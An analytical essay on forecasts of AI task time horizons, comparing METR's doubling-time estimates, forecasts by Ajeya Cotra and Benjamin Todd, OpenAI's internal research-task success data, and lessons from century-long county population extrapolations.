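The fastest trend was the most accurate, reaching 16 hours within days of Mythos Preview's release. The middle trend reaches 16 hours about two months later, and the slowest about six months later. But the same pattern could appear if the projections started from too low an estimate. If Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was ten hours, which is within METR's interval of 170 to 729 minutes (about 3 to 12 hours), the slowest trend would also have reached 16 hours in April.

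The three rows also provide less evidence than they appear to, because the last two measurements depend largely on the same few long tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to eight or 20 hours. Counting from Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time would be about four months at eight hours and less than six weeks at 20 hours. METR introduced its 16-hour limit on 8 May, when it added Mythos Preview to its page.

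The solution is to use longer tasks, but one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers could take that much time off.

Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November, and their doubling time of 3.6 months helps to judge the projections for that month. Applying it to Claude Opus 4.5 gives about 54 hours. That figure is also a projection, though with a better-informed slope. It suggests that the slowest trend was too low by a factor of 2.8, the middle one too low by 1.5, and the fastest too high by 1.7. The first error is larger than the uncertainty in the starting level allows, so the slowest trend probably had the wrong doubling time. The other two are within the usual error on a single model. A year of new data has therefore cast serious doubt on the 2019–2025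 average but hasn't settled whether 131 or 89 days was the better estimate.

### A forecast of 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was around 15 hours and her 80th around 40. Less than two months later, she called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

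She had started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. It was unclear whether growth had sped up recently, but she allowed for that possibility by raising her median to 24 hours.

Her percentiles convert into doubling times, starting from METR's estimate of about 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on its older task set, TH1. Reaching 24 hours by the end of 2026 requires a doubling every 173 days. Her 20th percentile requires a doubling every 245 days, and her 80th requires one every 131 days. Two weeks after the forecast, METR published a doubling time of 130.8 days for models released since 2023, which became one of its main estimates and was at the optimistic end of her range.

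If the 3.6-month doubling time has held since Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon at the end of 2026 will be about 67 hours, or 1.5 doublings above her median. The older task set's lower starting level accounts for about a tenth of that gap, and the doubling time for the rest.

Claude Opus 4.6 changed Cotra's mind, although she did not take literally the estimate that its time horizon was 12 hours. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though these projects were unusually well specified. She no longer thought it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

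Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year. Reaching 100 hours from 12 in February requires a doubling every 108 days, very close to METR's November estimate. The main risk to the forecast is that its starting level is wrong. At METR's November pace, starting from the lower limit of Claude Opus 4.6's interval gives 42 hours at the end of the year, and starting from the upper limit gives more than 500.

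Cotra also doubts that human working time is a good measure of difficulty for very long tasks. One person has to debug a single fault from start to finish, but a team can divide a month-long project, and nearly always divides a year-long one. If AI agents could split work as teams do, an agent that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

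In her full post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she describes a METR colleague's proposal to measure a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. Team time and solo time have been similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours. If the two diverge on longer tasks, the horizon in solo hours should start to grow superexponentially at about the level models reached in early 2026. In November, METR found an exponential trend on much longer tasks. This is some evidence against an immediate surge, though a small acceleration would be hard to see so soon.

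### The slowdown expected for 2026 or 2027

The February 2026 analysis correctly estimated the fast growth rate, with a doubling time of 3.5 months that is within a few days of METR's November estimate. It also predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but it is not yet clear whether this was right.

The November figure makes an early break unlikely. If the doubling time had gone from 3.5 months to seven at the end of January 2026, the time horizon projected from Claude Opus 4.5 would have reached 22 hours by late November, compared with 57 hours without a break. A change at the end of June would have given 36 hours. The gap between 36 and 57 hours is smaller than METR's usual error on one model, so a slowdown that began in the summer could have gone unnoticed. If no break comes by the end of 2027, the assumed break date will have been wrong.

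### Eighteen months of forecasts

Many forecasters besides Cotra underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions from several groups. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

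One of the scored questions was how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected three hours, which a model reached in April. Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, had predicted six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and in October he considered that prediction on track.

The difference probably comes from the doubling time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so its 80% horizon was probably between 23 and 34 minutes. For the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, it would have to double every five and a half to seven months, which is close to the long-run average, while reaching six hours by then would take a doubling every four to five months.

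Todd's other forecasts were less accurate. In 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He attributes his early errors largely to uncertainty about a trend break. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster growth would last or fade, so he often forecast halfway between the two, but growth stayed fast.

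Todd and Cotra describe nearly the same mistake in different terms. Cotra was unsure which doubling time applied, while Todd was unsure whether the faster one would last. A forecaster who gives some weight to the old rate in effect assigns some probability to an immediate break in the trend. This was a defensible hedge at the time. Over 21 months, seven-month doublings multiply the horizon by 8 and 3.5-month doublings multiply it by 64. A forecast midway between them in doublings multiplies it by 23, which is wrong by a factor of 2.8 whichever rate holds, but choosing the wrong rate would produce an eightfold error.

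Todd also misread the scale of some benchmarks. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, although on a logarithmic scale it equals a rise from 10% to 20%. This error came from the assumed shape of the curve, so a more accurate starting level would not have prevented it.

A few forecasts were too high or nearly right. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too optimistic. Events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in the scenario *AI 2027*, which still makes it one of the more accurate forecasts.

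thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who studies AI's effect on research, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR found a larger speed-up at Anthropic, 1.9 times, but its figure covers every cause of faster progress, and Greenblatt's may be narrower.

### Shorter tasks inside AI companies

All of these comparisons use benchmarks, and the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI does in real research. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long inside OpenAI and nine minutes long inside Google. The horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that the gap is widening.

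His main evidence is data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, which estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's success curve can convert these percentages into rough time horizons. The next table places each group of tasks at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 hours for the other.

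| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5.0 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon differs from METR's trend mostly in level. A line that starts at Claude Opus 4.5 and doubles every 3.6 months is 13 times as high as OpenAI's horizon in March and 19 times as high in October. Much of this gap is to be expected, because METR's times come from people new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. METR found similar exponential trends at different levels in other domains, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

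The 80% horizon barely rose between March and October, which supports Naam's claim about growth. It rose so little because the success curve became flatter. Doubling a task's length halved the odds of success in March but cut them by only 37% in October. The October 80% horizon happens to match Naam's figure of 16 minutes, although his figure includes adjustments that this calculation lacks.

However, the 80% result is sensitive to small changes in the data, because neither group of tasks came near 80% success and the curve has to be extrapolated far below two hours. If success on the two-to-four-hour tasks had been 50% in October instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes and its doubling time under five months. Naam used more detailed data than these four percentages, so his finding may well be right, but the four percentages aren't enough to establish it.

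OpenAI's data also measure something different from METR's, because METR gives every model the same tasks while OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI's earlier report from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that the company's researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time. An automated classifier judged whether tasks succeeded, and the results excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the November report, which counts only unaided successes, uses a stricter measure.

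The average success rate depends on the mix of tasks because success varies so much by the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. If requests were split evenly between the two, the average would be 52%. Moving a tenth of all requests from monitoring to coding would lower it to about 47% without any change in the AI. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports similar differences between broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure.

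According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If they moved to harder tasks, the figures understate progress. The article also reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Under Naam's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so this rate implies a doubling time of 3.7 months. By that measure, OpenAI's models improved about as fast as METR's trend during months when the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work barely changed.

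Progress on real work could still be slower, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and a program can't check the choice of a research direction in this way. Epoch AI makes a similar point about its own finding of faster progress, which rests mainly on programming and mathematics. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

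Naam has shown a large difference in level, and the case for a longer doubling time is plausible but unproven. The difference in level alone can move a projected date by about 15 months. At METR's November doubling time, Claude Opus 4.5's line reaches a working month in May 2027. OpenAI's internal 50% horizon, starting from 133 minutes in October 2026, would reach that length in about August 2028 at the same pace, or in about May 2029 with five-month doublings. Anyone forecasting when AI will complete month-long tasks therefore needs to specify whose tasks they mean.

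### A century of county populations

Forecasters in other fields have much longer records to check. Rayer (2004), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Trend Extrapolation Methods for Population Projections*, tested simple extrapolations for 2,482 US counties with census data from 1900 to 2000. He used 10 to 50 years of past data to project 10 to 50 years ahead, and compared seven methods and three averages of them.

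Errors grew roughly in proportion to the length of the projection. The amount of past data used made little difference, although using 20 years instead of 10 helped somewhat. Averages of several methods' projections were at least as accurate as projections from the best individual methods.

Neither of the first two findings applies easily to the time horizon. A county that grows 1% a year takes about 70 years to double, so even a 50-year projection covers less than one doubling. If the assumed growth rate is wrong by half a percentage point a year, the projection is off by about 5% after ten years and 28% after fifty, so the error grows almost linearly. But two projections of the time horizon with doubling times of 3.6 and 4.3 months differ by 46% after one year and by a factor of 6.6 after five. That difference grows linearly only if the forecaster measures it in doublings or months of delay.

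Rayer's result about the past period also describes a typical county and leaves out the extremes. When he projected 50 years ahead with constant percentage growth, using only ten years of data, a few fast-growing counties pushed the average error into the millions of percent. With 40 years of data, the average error fell to 612%. The length of the estimation window mattered a lot for the counties whose growth most resembled AI's, and longer windows helped because extreme growth tended to slow. This is a good reason to expect a reversion, even though those who expected one in 2025 were wrong.

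Rayer found that a projection's start date affected the direction of its error much more than the projection's length did. Ten-year projections were typically too low when starting in 1970, too high when starting in 1980, and too low again when starting in 1990, whichever past period they were based on. Nearly all the AI forecasts that Todd scored began shortly before or during the same phase of fast growth, so their shared error counts as little more than one miss. A forecaster who raises every new projection to correct for it could overshoot if growth slows in 2027.
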